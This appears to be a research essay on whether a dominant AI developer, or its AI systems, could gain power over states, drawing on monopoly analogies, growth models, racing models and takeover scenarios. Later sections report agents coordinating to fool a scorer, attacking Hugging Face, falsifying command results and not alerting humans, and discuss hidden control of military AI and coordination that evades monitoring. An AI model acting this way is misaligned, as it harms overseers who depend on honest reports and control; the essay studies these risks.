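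Technology weakened AT&T's monopoly before the courts ended it. Microwave radio could carry long-distance calls without cables, and in 1969 regulators let a small company called MCI use it to compete with AT&T. The Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and on 1 January 1984 the company split off its local telephone businesses into seven independent regional companies.

Frontier AI combines features of both cases:

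| Feature | Atomic bomb | Bell System | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where the main rivals were | Abroad | At home | Both |
| What a rival had to duplicate | Scientific knowledge and huge factories | Wires to millions of buildings | Research, chips and data centres |
| How long the advantage stayed useful | Until a rival tested its own bomb | Decades | Months, on the record up to 2026 |
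| Who could use the product | Only the state | Anyone who paid | Anyone who pays, for released models |
| What the state wanted | A weapon under its control | Affordable service everywhere | Growth, safety and military strength |

AI shares the features that made the atomic bomb monopoly short. A capable rival state has its own developers, knowledge spreads, and each success shows others that the goal is achievable. AI may be even harder to keep secret, because the public can use most frontier models and competitors can train their own models on the answers. But export controls on chips might stay effective longer than the uranium policy did, because uranium turned out to be common, whereas a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips.

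A dominant AI developer would most resemble Bell for customers who have built their work around its agents and would find it hard to switch. But a telephone wire from 1930 still carried calls in 1960, while a model from 2024 is already obsolete. An AI monopoly would last as long as Bell's only if progress slowed enough for earlier investments to keep their value, and if the government kept foreign competitors out of its market.

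### A backer can change its mind

A state that can create a monopoly can usually regulate it, seize it or break it up. The American government set Bell's prices for decades, ran the telephone system itself for a year from August 1918, and eventually broke the company up. Price regulation may be the most important of these powers for a dominant AI developer, because limiting the firm's profit leaves it less money to turn into political or military strength.

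A government that can end a monopoly may still leave it in place for decades. Bell kept its position for seventy years under governments that could have acted at any time. By 1981, the Defense Department depended so heavily on Bell's network that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked for the antitrust case to be dropped on national security grounds. A military that ran on one developer's AI would have an even stronger reason to protect that developer.

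Political support is less stable than military dependence, so a developer that owed its lead to one president could lose it under the next. In *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, Novak expects Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections, to investigate companies that were close to the Trump administration. Commentators also disagree about the government's role. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) wants public ownership because he regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction, while the R Street Institute opposes both state control and state ownership in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

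A government that backs a single developer can't stop other governments from backing rivals. The US Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, a wartime ally, but Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952, and France and China followed in the 1960s. If the United States backed a single AI developer, China would have more reason to back one of its own, and American allies might do the same to avoid depending on a foreign monopoly. Each developer could then dominate its home market without any of them dominating the world. A developer that dominated its home market would still answer to its government, unless it gained enough influence to decide what that government did.

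## From the largest company to power over states

Google has far more revenue than Anthropic or OpenAI, but most of it comes from advertising and other older businesses. Of the two companies that mainly sell AI, Anthropic had the higher revenue in the third quarter of 2026. It took in $16.96 billion, a pace of about $68 billion a year, according to iXBT's *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI took in about $10 billion. Some of the gap comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales.

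World output is roughly $100 trillion a year, the round figure used in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Anthropic's revenue is about 0.07% of that, or 0.06% if output is nearer $120 trillion. These percentages overstate the company's share of output, because output counts only the value that a firm adds. A developer that takes in $68 billion and pays $50 billion of it to suppliers adds $18 billion.

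### Ten years of doubling

If Anthropic's share of world output doubled every year, it would be about 9% after seven years, roughly twice Germany's share today, and would pass half in the tenth year. Governments would therefore have years to respond to a company of unprecedented size.

Recent growth is weak evidence about whether a developer's share of world output could keep doubling. Anthropic's revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third. If revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would equal half of today's world output in a little over four years. If the growth rate instead kept falling by two-thirds each quarter, revenue would level off at about $84 billion a year, less than 0.1% of world output.

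OpenAI's figures also show how quickly such forecasts can fail. In September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that its annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) put the annualised figure at about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had an operating profit to spend on gaining power in the third quarter. Their operating losses were $10.9 billion and $567 million respectively, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

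A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggests treating half of world output as an upper bound on what an actor would need, since an actor with that much could probably win by brute force. An actor might need much less if it only had to defeat the world's armies. In the discussion under Grace's post, Christiano wrote that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if its productivity rose a thousandfold. Anthropic would reach the same size, about a trillion dollars a year, after four doublings of its revenue. But revenue doesn't automatically become military power. Christiano expected AI to suit productive work better than war, which needs large investments in people and equipment.

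### How a larger economy could pull away

In his Forethought essay, Tom Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. He calls his answer speculative.

At present, a country can use its output to build more machines, but it can't build more workers. If AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, output would buy more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then get faster and faster. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly. Davidson illustrates the case with a hyperbolic equation:

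Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. When output is Y, its proportional growth rate is kY, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose two countries don't trade or copy each other, and one starts 50% larger. If the smaller one grows by 3% a year at first, the larger one grows by 4.5%.

| Years | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share of the total |
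| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 66% |
| 20 | 15 | 2.5 | 86% |
| 22 | 150 | 2.9 | 98% |

The larger country always stays about 11 years ahead, but its share grows because each year of progress is worth more than the last, as with Kokotajlo's two cars on the ramp.

In this example the equation gives infinite output after 22.2 years, so it must stop holding before then. Davidson's argument requires much less growth. If two countries follow the same accelerating path 14 years apart, and output eventually doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, with 128 times the follower's output, or more than 99% of their combined total.

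For a company, the equation implies the opposite. A company with 0.07% of world output would initially grow about 1,400 times more slowly than the rest of the world combined, and its share would shrink towards zero. The argument applies to a company only once its output exceeds everyone else's combined, or if something else makes it grow faster than the equation predicts for its size.

### Trade and copying

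Countries that trade grow as one economy, so the largest country doesn't automatically pull ahead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio of American output to the rest of the world's would rise from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States about 73% of world output. The same increase would give China two-thirds. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. An eightfold increase would give Anthropic only about 0.5%.

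No country can make everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. The United States, for instance, would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson replies that a leading country could reduce its trade with the others gradually, or accept the loss for a short time. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced 60% of the world total would still produce 60% of it. It could also threaten a break to negotiate better terms.

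He finds copying the most convincing objection. Followers can grow faster than leaders, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century, because they don't have to discover everything themselves. Advances in AI already spread through publications and sales, and buyers could also reverse-engineer chips and robots. To stop all this, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making profitable sales abroad.

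Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the country that leads in AI. In Davidson's example, American AI directs workers in German factories to build advanced robots, and those robots build more robots in Germany. If several American companies compete to sell the AI, the German firms may keep most of the gains. If only one company sells it, that company can charge monopoly prices and refuse to help foreigners copy its technology. A monopoly at home could therefore make it easier for a country to outgrow the others, even if the company itself never governs.

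Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the United States and its allies are most likely to make that effort, by extending their export controls against authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also do it. Neither case involves a company winning by outselling its competitors.

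An economic lead could also end when the leader reached the limits of technology and the others caught up. Davidson suggests that the leader could make its position permanent by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth. But if each country claimed resources in proportion to its output, the leader would keep its share without increasing it.

### One company against the rest of the world

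In an appendix, Davidson considers whether a single company could do the same and finds it unlikely but "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on frontier AI. Once AI did far more mental work than people, the monopoly would give it nearly all of the world's effective mental labour. It would then need more than half of the world's physical capital, such as factories, machines and power stations.

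He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion, or four times the world's annual output. A company couldn't buy that much, but it might build machines that build more machines. If it started with $1 trillion of such capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. The table shows how long it would take to pass $400 trillion at other growth rates.

| Time for the company's capital to double | Time to grow from $1 trillion to $400 trillion |
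| --- | --- |
| 1 month | About 9 months |
| 3 months | A little over 2 years |
| 1 year | Almost 9 years |
| 30 years, the recent doubling time of national output | About 260 years |

The company would have to keep its monopoly on AI that whole time. If a rival developed equally good AI before then, the rest of the world would have more factories to use it in, and would learn more from running them. These estimates also assume that nobody else builds anything. If the rest of the world's capital doubled every two years and the company's doubled every year, the company would need about 17 years.

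Davidson estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, so at first he bet against the company. He later decided that it would have better AI than he had assumed, because he thought the relevant moment was the end of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without needing more chips. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, he still bet against the company, but described the most plausible case as a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital and a robot population that doubles every month, then faster. To succeed, the company would need almost 11 doublings in six months, or one every 17 days on average.

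Kokotajlo was more confident in the same discussion. He argued that copying happens at human speed, because foreign engineers need months to take a product apart and work out how to make it. If the leader's technology were advancing 100 times faster than normal, the copy would be obsolete before anyone could sell it. Davidson answered that foreign engineers would have AI too, but Kokotajlo thought AI six months behind the leader's would be far too slow to help. In his scenario, the company sells software, medicines and entertainment, uses the money to buy raw materials and labour, and builds a robot economy that eventually makes the money unnecessary.

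They also disagreed about existing companies. Davidson thought ASML could demand a large share of the gains, since it could wait six months and deal with the second AI developer instead. Kokotajlo expected the leader to hack ASML, buy it or hire away its staff and suppliers. Davidson doubted hacking would work, because ASML keeps its secrets on computers without internet access and in its employees' heads. If hacking failed, replacing ASML would take many months, which a company with a six-month lead might not have.

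### Whether this avoids an explosion

Davidson's argument about countries requires explosive economic growth, but not an intelligence explosion. Even if AI improved gradually and stopped improving once it could do every job, growth could still accelerate as robots built more robots. But if annual growth stayed at 3%, a country's share of world output would depend on ordinary differences in growth rates, which have never given one country more than 99% of world output.

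His argument about a company does depend on an intelligence explosion, at least in the version he now thinks most plausible. Kokotajlo's reply about copying also depends on one, because a copy is worthless only if the leader advances much faster than people can study its products. If the leader advanced at an ordinary pace, foreign engineers would have time to copy a product and sell it.

A company could avoid this requirement by keeping its monopoly for longer. Davidson mentions that it might do this by continually buying the world's chips or sabotaging its rivals, and that it could then outgrow the world much more easily. If its capital doubled once a year, the monopoly would have to last almost nine years. Bell kept its monopoly for much longer, but it was a regulated company in one country. An AI company would have to keep a worldwide monopoly while its factories took over most of the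 economy.

### Nuclear weapons

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected to Davidson that economic size doesn't give a country power over one with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either. As long as enough of their weapons would survive a first strike, both countries can threaten damage that would outweigh anything the United States could gain.

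Davidson conceded that he had overlooked this. One reply in the discussion was that a country with such a large economic lead would eventually have the technology to destroy an opponent's weapons before the opponent could use them. That may be right, but a country could have 90% of world output and still need to find every submarine, intercept every missile or survive the attack.

A company is in a worse position because it has no nuclear weapons. It depends on its government's weapons for protection from foreign states, and nothing similar protects it from that government.

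### Taxation and confiscation

Christiano accepted that a major power might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he expected a dominant company to lose its assets to confiscation first.

A state can bring a company under control by seizing its data centres, appointing new managers, cancelling its licences or ordering suppliers to stop serving it. The last of these would work quickly on today's developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware. The company would also have to put its factories in some country. As Davidson notes, if American companies built most of their robots in Germany, the output would be German and the German government could tax it.

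Taxes alone could be enough to keep a company from gaining power over states. Suppose a company doubles in size every year by reinvesting all its profits. If the state takes half of those profits, the company grows by only 50% a year. Starting from Anthropic's present size, it would then need about 16 years, instead of between nine and ten, to reach half of today's world output. The state could raise the rate at any time during those years.

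A government must notice the threat before it can act. Grace, summarizing Bostrom, points out that authorities can easily monitor a very large project but may miss a small secret one. A company that becomes dominant by selling its products to half the world can't hide its size, although it might hide what its best models can do. Gradual progress also makes confiscation more rewarding, because the state can use seized models for years, even if many researchers resign. Rapid progress may make them obsolete within months.

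The main reason to doubt Christiano is that governments may not want to act. They may fear losing tax revenue, jobs or an advantage over China. Davidson expects a dominant company to lobby hard, fight antitrust cases in court, warn that disruption would damage the economy and try to make the government depend on its services. If this worked for long enough, the company might become too important to confiscate.

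### Controlling the government instead of fighting it

In the *Review*, Kokotajlo wrote that "it's common for small entities to gain control of large entities". He pictured a company taking over the US government through lobbying and activism, helped by its technology and perhaps some trickery, rather than by going to war with it.

Commenters on Grace's post discussed how a few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec empire and another few hundred conquered the Incas. Critics pointed out that European diseases killed many of the defenders and that large numbers of local people joined the invaders. Kokotajlo replied that an AI trying to take over would also find human allies. A company might find them in a political party, a ministry or the army. If so, its success would depend on how much influence it has at the right moment, and its share of world output is a poor guide to that.

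In the exchange with Davidson, Kokotajlo gave a more concrete example, in which the leading company proposes that all American developers pool their compute in one project to beat China. The company would give patriotic reasons in public, but under the detailed terms its managers would run the project and its models would get most of the compute. It would gain its rivals' resources with the government's help, without seizing anything. Kokotajlo thought this could happen within months in an atmosphere of emergency. If progress were gradual, opponents would probably have more time to examine the terms.

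*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), by the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, describes a slower process in which governments that want growth and fear foreign competitors give AI companies their own legal and regulatory system. This helps the AI companies buy firms in other industries, such as energy and logistics. Because of security concerns, the enlarged companies then become partnerships with the state and part of its security apparatus. They can punish a country by cutting off its access to essential software, which would have much the same effect as a general strike. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme. It depends on how well the leading companies are protected from competition, and on advanced AI still needing a lot of capital and secret knowledge.

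These accounts combine three kinds of influence that differ in how much control they give.

**Dependence.** If tax offices, hospitals and the army all use one company's models, the company can threaten to withdraw them. Suppose changing suppliers would take the government six months and cause $50 billion in disruption. The government might give the company a tax break worth $10 billion a year to avoid that. It would be much less likely to let the company choose the defence minister, because that would be worse than the disruption. The threat also becomes weaker after its first use, since the government would start looking for other suppliers.

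A government can prepare by keeping copies of the models on its own computers, so that the company could withhold only its improvements. If models improve by a few per cent a year, the old copies would remain nearly as good for a long time, but if they improve very quickly, the government would need the company again within months. Competitors also reduce the government's dependence, and up to 2026 the closest ones were only months behind. A company would therefore need lasting market dominance before it could rely on threats to withhold its technology.

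**Lobbying.** A company of Anthropic's size could spend almost $700 million a year on politics with 1% of its revenue. Money can win a favourable rule when few voters care about it, but it is less reliable on a question everyone is watching, and other industries would spend on the opposite side. The AI companies' campaign for an antitrust exemption had won nothing from Congress by the end of November 2026, although several of the richest developers supported some form of coordination. Much more persuasive AI could change this, and Davidson suspected that his disagreement with Kokotajlo depended partly on how good AI would become at persuasion and strategy. Even then, a company would have to keep winning elections and court cases, or find a way to make them irrelevant.

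A company that secretly controlled the AI systems running weapons and government offices wouldn't have to persuade anyone to follow its orders. Past rulers needed soldiers, police and officials, who could refuse. Carvalho expects AI and robots to end this dependence, because a country's military strength would no longer be tied to its population. If those systems obeyed the company, the government would lose the means to confiscate anything from it.

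This would give a company the most control, but it also depends the most on other people's choices and mistakes. The government would have to let machines replace most of the people who could refuse an order, and buy most of those machines from one supplier. The company would have to keep a hidden way to direct them, and inspectors would have to miss it. If the company were one of three equal suppliers of a country's military AI, its rivals would control systems that could resist it. A government could also protect itself by writing and testing its own updates. None of these conditions depends on rapid progress. A state could reach this position over twenty years by renewing the same contract, with each renewal looking cheaper and safer than changing suppliers.

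Attempts to gain power over other states could make such control easier. *The Manhattan Trap* lists three dangers of an international race to superintelligence: war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and the undermining of liberal democracy. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to accept more secrecy and fewer suppliers.

It may also be hard to tell whether a company has captured the government or been captured by it. In Carvalho's account, the companies become part of the security state, so officials might end up directing them. If the president could dismiss a company's managers and those managers couldn't influence the president's orders, the government would have gained power through the company.

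Even complete control of the American government would not amount to a decisive strategic advantage. The company would have the American nuclear arsenal and about a quarter of world output, the same position from which the United States starts in Davidson's argument. It could block foreign sales more easily than an elected government, because it could ignore the exporters and voters who would lose from this. But it would still have to exceed half of world output or find another way to defeat other nuclear powers. American allies make up much of the bloc that already has more than half of world output, and they might leave it if a company took over the American government.

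## From a dominant developer to a dominant AI system

If one company gained power over a government, or even over most of the world, its managers would hold that power unless the company's AI systems took it from them. To do so, those systems would have to act together against the people who run them. This would take a lot of coordination, because a frontier developer runs a huge number of copies at once, sells several models, keeps others for its own research, and replaces most of them within a year or two.

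### What would make many copies one actor

Copies of a model have the same weights (trained parameters), so a request that makes one copy misbehave will usually have the same effect on a million others. But copies that behave alike don't necessarily work together. If one copy negotiates a contract for the buyer and another for the seller, each could follow its own client's instructions and push for a better price.

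Whether copies of a model have a reason to cooperate depends on what their goals are about. If training gives each copy the goal of scoring highly on its own task, the copies may compete for computing time even though their motives are similar. If training gives every copy the goal of maximizing the world's factory output, a copy that gains power serves the goals of all the others. Different models from one company could also end up with different goals, though training one model on another's answers might make their goals more alike.

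Copies with a common goal would still have to coordinate. They could send messages, or each could predict what the others will do because they reason in much the same way. Prediction leaves no messages for people to find, but it probably works only for simple plans, such as behaving well until an obvious opportunity arises. A developer can try to prevent communication by running copies on separate machines and recording what they send.

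To pursue a long-term plan, a misaligned AI would also have to pass its goals from one generation of models to the next. AI now does much of the work of building its successors, which gives a misaligned model an opportunity to influence their training. But it would face the same difficulty as the developer, since nobody yet knows how to give a new model exactly the intended goals. Suppose a model's goals have an 80% chance of surviving each replacement. They would then have a 64% chance of surviving two replacements and an 11% chance of surviving ten. A slow takeoff involves more replacements, so it is harder for one AI to keep pursuing the same plan. But a takeover doesn't require this continuity, because a later model could develop bad goals of its own and inherit the position that earlier, harmless models had gained.

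### What the Hugging Face agents did

The most detailed evidence on coordination among copies comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned.

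OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them apart. Many had impossible tasks, though neither OpenAI nor the test's designers intended this. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and began working together to cheat. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got their answers, so they looked for ways to fool it, but OpenAI hadn't set up such a check. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

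The agents divided up the work without anyone telling them to. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger computing budget, and the second agent became a major coordinator. While active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but might produce information for the rest. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

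The agents often coordinated poorly. One gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and another accidentally impersonated a fellow agent. Some agents disagreed about how far to go. One refused to take part in the attack, and another blocked a proposal to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this social engineering. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none of those agents tried to do so.

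Most of the activity came from one internal model. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes roughly 5% to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models therefore didn't need identical weights to take part, although these two came from the same company and may have had similar training.

This is strong evidence that copies meant to be kept separate may not be in practice, and that they can organise themselves within days. It is much weaker evidence of a lasting common goal. The agents were taking the same test and faced the same obstacle, which gave them a reason to cooperate while the test lasted. METR used AI to classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. For 97 of them, the motives included getting information about the scorer or access to it, while 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications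 in detail.

The handover between agents took place within one test, so it is weak evidence about whether goals would survive the training of a new model. Some methods did outlast the agents that invented them, because a later group found the old messages and copied a technique for proving who had written what. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

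### Losing control without a sudden jump

In Kokotajlo's slow scenario, one AI gradually pulls ahead until it can defeat all opposition. It would need much more persistent goals than the Hugging Face agents showed, because at first every system in the scenario has some reason to obey the authorities. Clarke and Martin point out that the winner must overcome rival AI systems as well as people, so it needs very strong capabilities. But it starts with the resources of a leading project, so its task is easier than that of an AI starting from nothing.

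The systems in Christiano's slow scenarios don't need one of them to pull ahead:

| Scenario | Systems in control at the end | When people lose control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo's single winner | One | When the leading AI can defeat everyone else |
| Christiano's gradual loss | Many | At no identifiable moment |
| Christiano's failed repairs | Many | When the systems can control the measurements that people use to check them |
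| Christiano's crisis | Many | When automated systems fail one after another during a war, disaster or cyberattack |

In the gradual version, AI systems pursue targets that are close to what people want but not the same, such as fewer reported crimes. Reported crime can fall because crime falls or because people stop reporting it. As the systems take over more decisions, people slowly lose influence while the numbers look good, and this doesn't require any AI to seize power.

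These scenarios involve many systems, but the systems could all come from one developer. If a dominant company supplied the police, the banks and the tax office, copies of its models could gradually take over decisions without forming a plan together. Market dominance could also make Kokotajlo's scenario easier, because there would be fewer rival AI systems to defeat. But in Christiano's scenarios, competition is a large part of why companies keep deploying systems that cause trouble. A dominant developer would face less competitive pressure, though it would still want to earn money from its customers.

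Slow takeovers also depend on people giving power to AI systems voluntarily, often for good reasons. After ten years, a hospital may no longer employ enough people to work without them. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability p that its AI systems are misaligned, and that they would then cause losses of L. Switching them off costs W, so doing so is worthwhile if

p × L > W

Suppose the probability of a loss, p, is 5% and the size of the loss, L, is twice the country's annual output. The expected loss is then 10% of annual output. If switching the systems off would cost 1% of annual output in the second year, the government should do it. If the cost has risen to 20% by the tenth year, the government will keep them, even though it is just as suspicious as before. If three suppliers each provided a third of the systems, the government could switch off one supplier's systems at a cost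 of about 7% of annual output, or less because the other two could take over some of the work. But this would not remove the risk if all three suppliers' systems had the same flaw.

L is a fixed sum in the calculation, but a permanent loss of control could be far worse than two years of lost output. A government that understood this would accept a much higher cost of withdrawal. Agreeing on p may be the harder problem when the systems are working well and their supplier insists they are safe.

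### One chance at alignment or several

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several superintelligent AI systems would be safer for humanity than one. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values, so humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome if a single AI becomes dominant. If a large population of AIs survives instead, about a tenth of them will be aligned, and this minority might still protect people, much as small states gain influence by joining coalitions.

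How much this helps depends on how many allies humanity needs. The table compares a single AI with five equally powerful AIs whose chances of being aligned are independent.

| What humanity needs | One AI, 10% chance | Five AIs, 10% chance each | One AI, 90% chance | Five AIs, 90% chance each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one aligned AI | 10% | 41% | 90% | Over 99.9% |
| A majority aligned | 10% | 0.9% | 90% | 99% |
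| All aligned | 10% | 0.001% | 90% | 59% |

If each AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, having five is better than having one only if a minority of aligned AIs is enough to protect people. This may be true if defence is easy, because one aligned AI could then protect people from the other four. If one misaligned AI can do irreparable damage before anyone stops it, all of them need to be aligned, and every extra AI adds to the danger. In the Lag-Attack-Defense model, this would correspond to attacks taking less time than defences.

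The chances are also unlikely to be independent. A million copies of one model provide only about one chance of an ally, since they share whatever goals training gave them. Models from different companies are more varied, but developers use similar methods, hire each other's researchers and sometimes train on each other's outputs. If there is a 50% chance that all five share a single outcome, and their outcomes are otherwise independent, the probability of at least one ally falls from 41% to about 25%. But common methods help when humanity needs every AI to be aligned, because a technique that works for one is more likely to work for all.

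Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see the same trade-off. The variety that makes a population of AIs harder to defeat could also stop developers from using one strategy to align them all. More projects would also make it harder to detect and disable dangerous AI, or to get everyone to agree not to build it. Even with many aligned systems, humanity could become a "civilian casualty" if the AIs fought a long war with one another. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still prefer several systems, but they admit the answer could change if lasting conflict is likely enough.

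In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) makes the related argument that relying on a single AI would require aligning it perfectly on the first attempt. That requirement applies if one AI improves itself too fast for anyone to correct it. A company that became dominant over ten years would release many generations of models and could learn from early failures, as long as none was irreversible.

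### What a secure lead is worth

The strongest opposing argument is that competition may lower each developer's chance of getting alignment right. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

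A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team has to set its safety slightly below s − Δ, where s is now the leader's safety level, so its expected payoff is at most about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). Overtaking the leader is therefore worthwhile only if

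s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ / e

The leader can raise its safety level to Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.2, that safety level is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.6, the chance of disaster falls to 40%. Once Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe. Halving the enmity raises this safety level as much as doubling the lead does.

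More teams usually make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. With maximum enmity and random capabilities between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. But more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% for two teams to 1.3% for five.

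In the model, a leader with no serious rival chooses complete safety because it gives up nothing. A real company would lose sales while it delayed a release for testing. Suppose another month of testing would lower the probability of a disaster by one percentage point, and a disaster would cost the company $200 billion and everyone else $10 trillion. The extra month is then worth $2 billion to the company and $100 billion to everyone else. If the delay costs the company $5 billion in profit, it won't do the extra testing, even if it has no competitors. Liability rules or a regulator could change this.

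Market dominance also doesn't always mean a secure lead, since Δ could still be small if a foreign government's project or a rival's unreleased model were close behind.

Which argument is stronger depends on whether a single developer's extra caution makes up for the loss of other chances to build an aligned AI. If five developers each have an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%. If humanity needs only one aligned AI, a single developer is therefore safer only if extra caution raises its own chance from 10% to more than 41%. If the five developers would either all succeed or all fail, any improvement over 10% is enough. If humanity needs most of the AIs to be aligned, a single developer is safer even without extra caution.

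### More time to notice, and more time to depend

Slow progress gives people more chances to catch a misaligned AI before it can defeat them. Suppose a reliable fix takes nine months from the first sign of a problem. If a new generation arrives every six months, the next one will appear before the fix is ready, but if generations are 18 months apart, there is time to repair the fault and test the result. According to METR, OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A developer whose next, more capable model was years away would have had longer to act on such signs.

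The extra time is less useful if repairs hide the problem. Clarke and Martin think the most dangerous case is one where developers can fix each fault they see until the systems become too capable for this to work. With each successful repair, people become more confident about handing over decisions. If repairs never worked, governments might stop much sooner, after a series of obvious failures. Slow progress doesn't by itself determine whether repairs will keep working, and it gives customers more years to become dependent.

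A dominant developer would have some advantages in finding and fixing faults. If a fault appears once in ten million tasks and the developer's models do a hundred million tasks a day, the fault will cause about ten failures a day. A smaller developer whose models do a million tasks a day might wait ten days for a single failure. The dominant developer could also correct every copy with one update, but a bad update would reach every copy just as quickly. Customers would have no equally capable model from another developer that they could use to check the dominant developer's claims.

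None of these advantages helps much against an AI that hides what it is doing. In at least 96 of the records METR examined, or about 7%, agents had falsified the result of some command. The examples METR found were small tests of ways to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more sophisticated falsification. If a dominant developer's AI wanted to deceive people and could alter the records they relied on, they might keep seeing reassuring evidence through ten more years of gradual progress.
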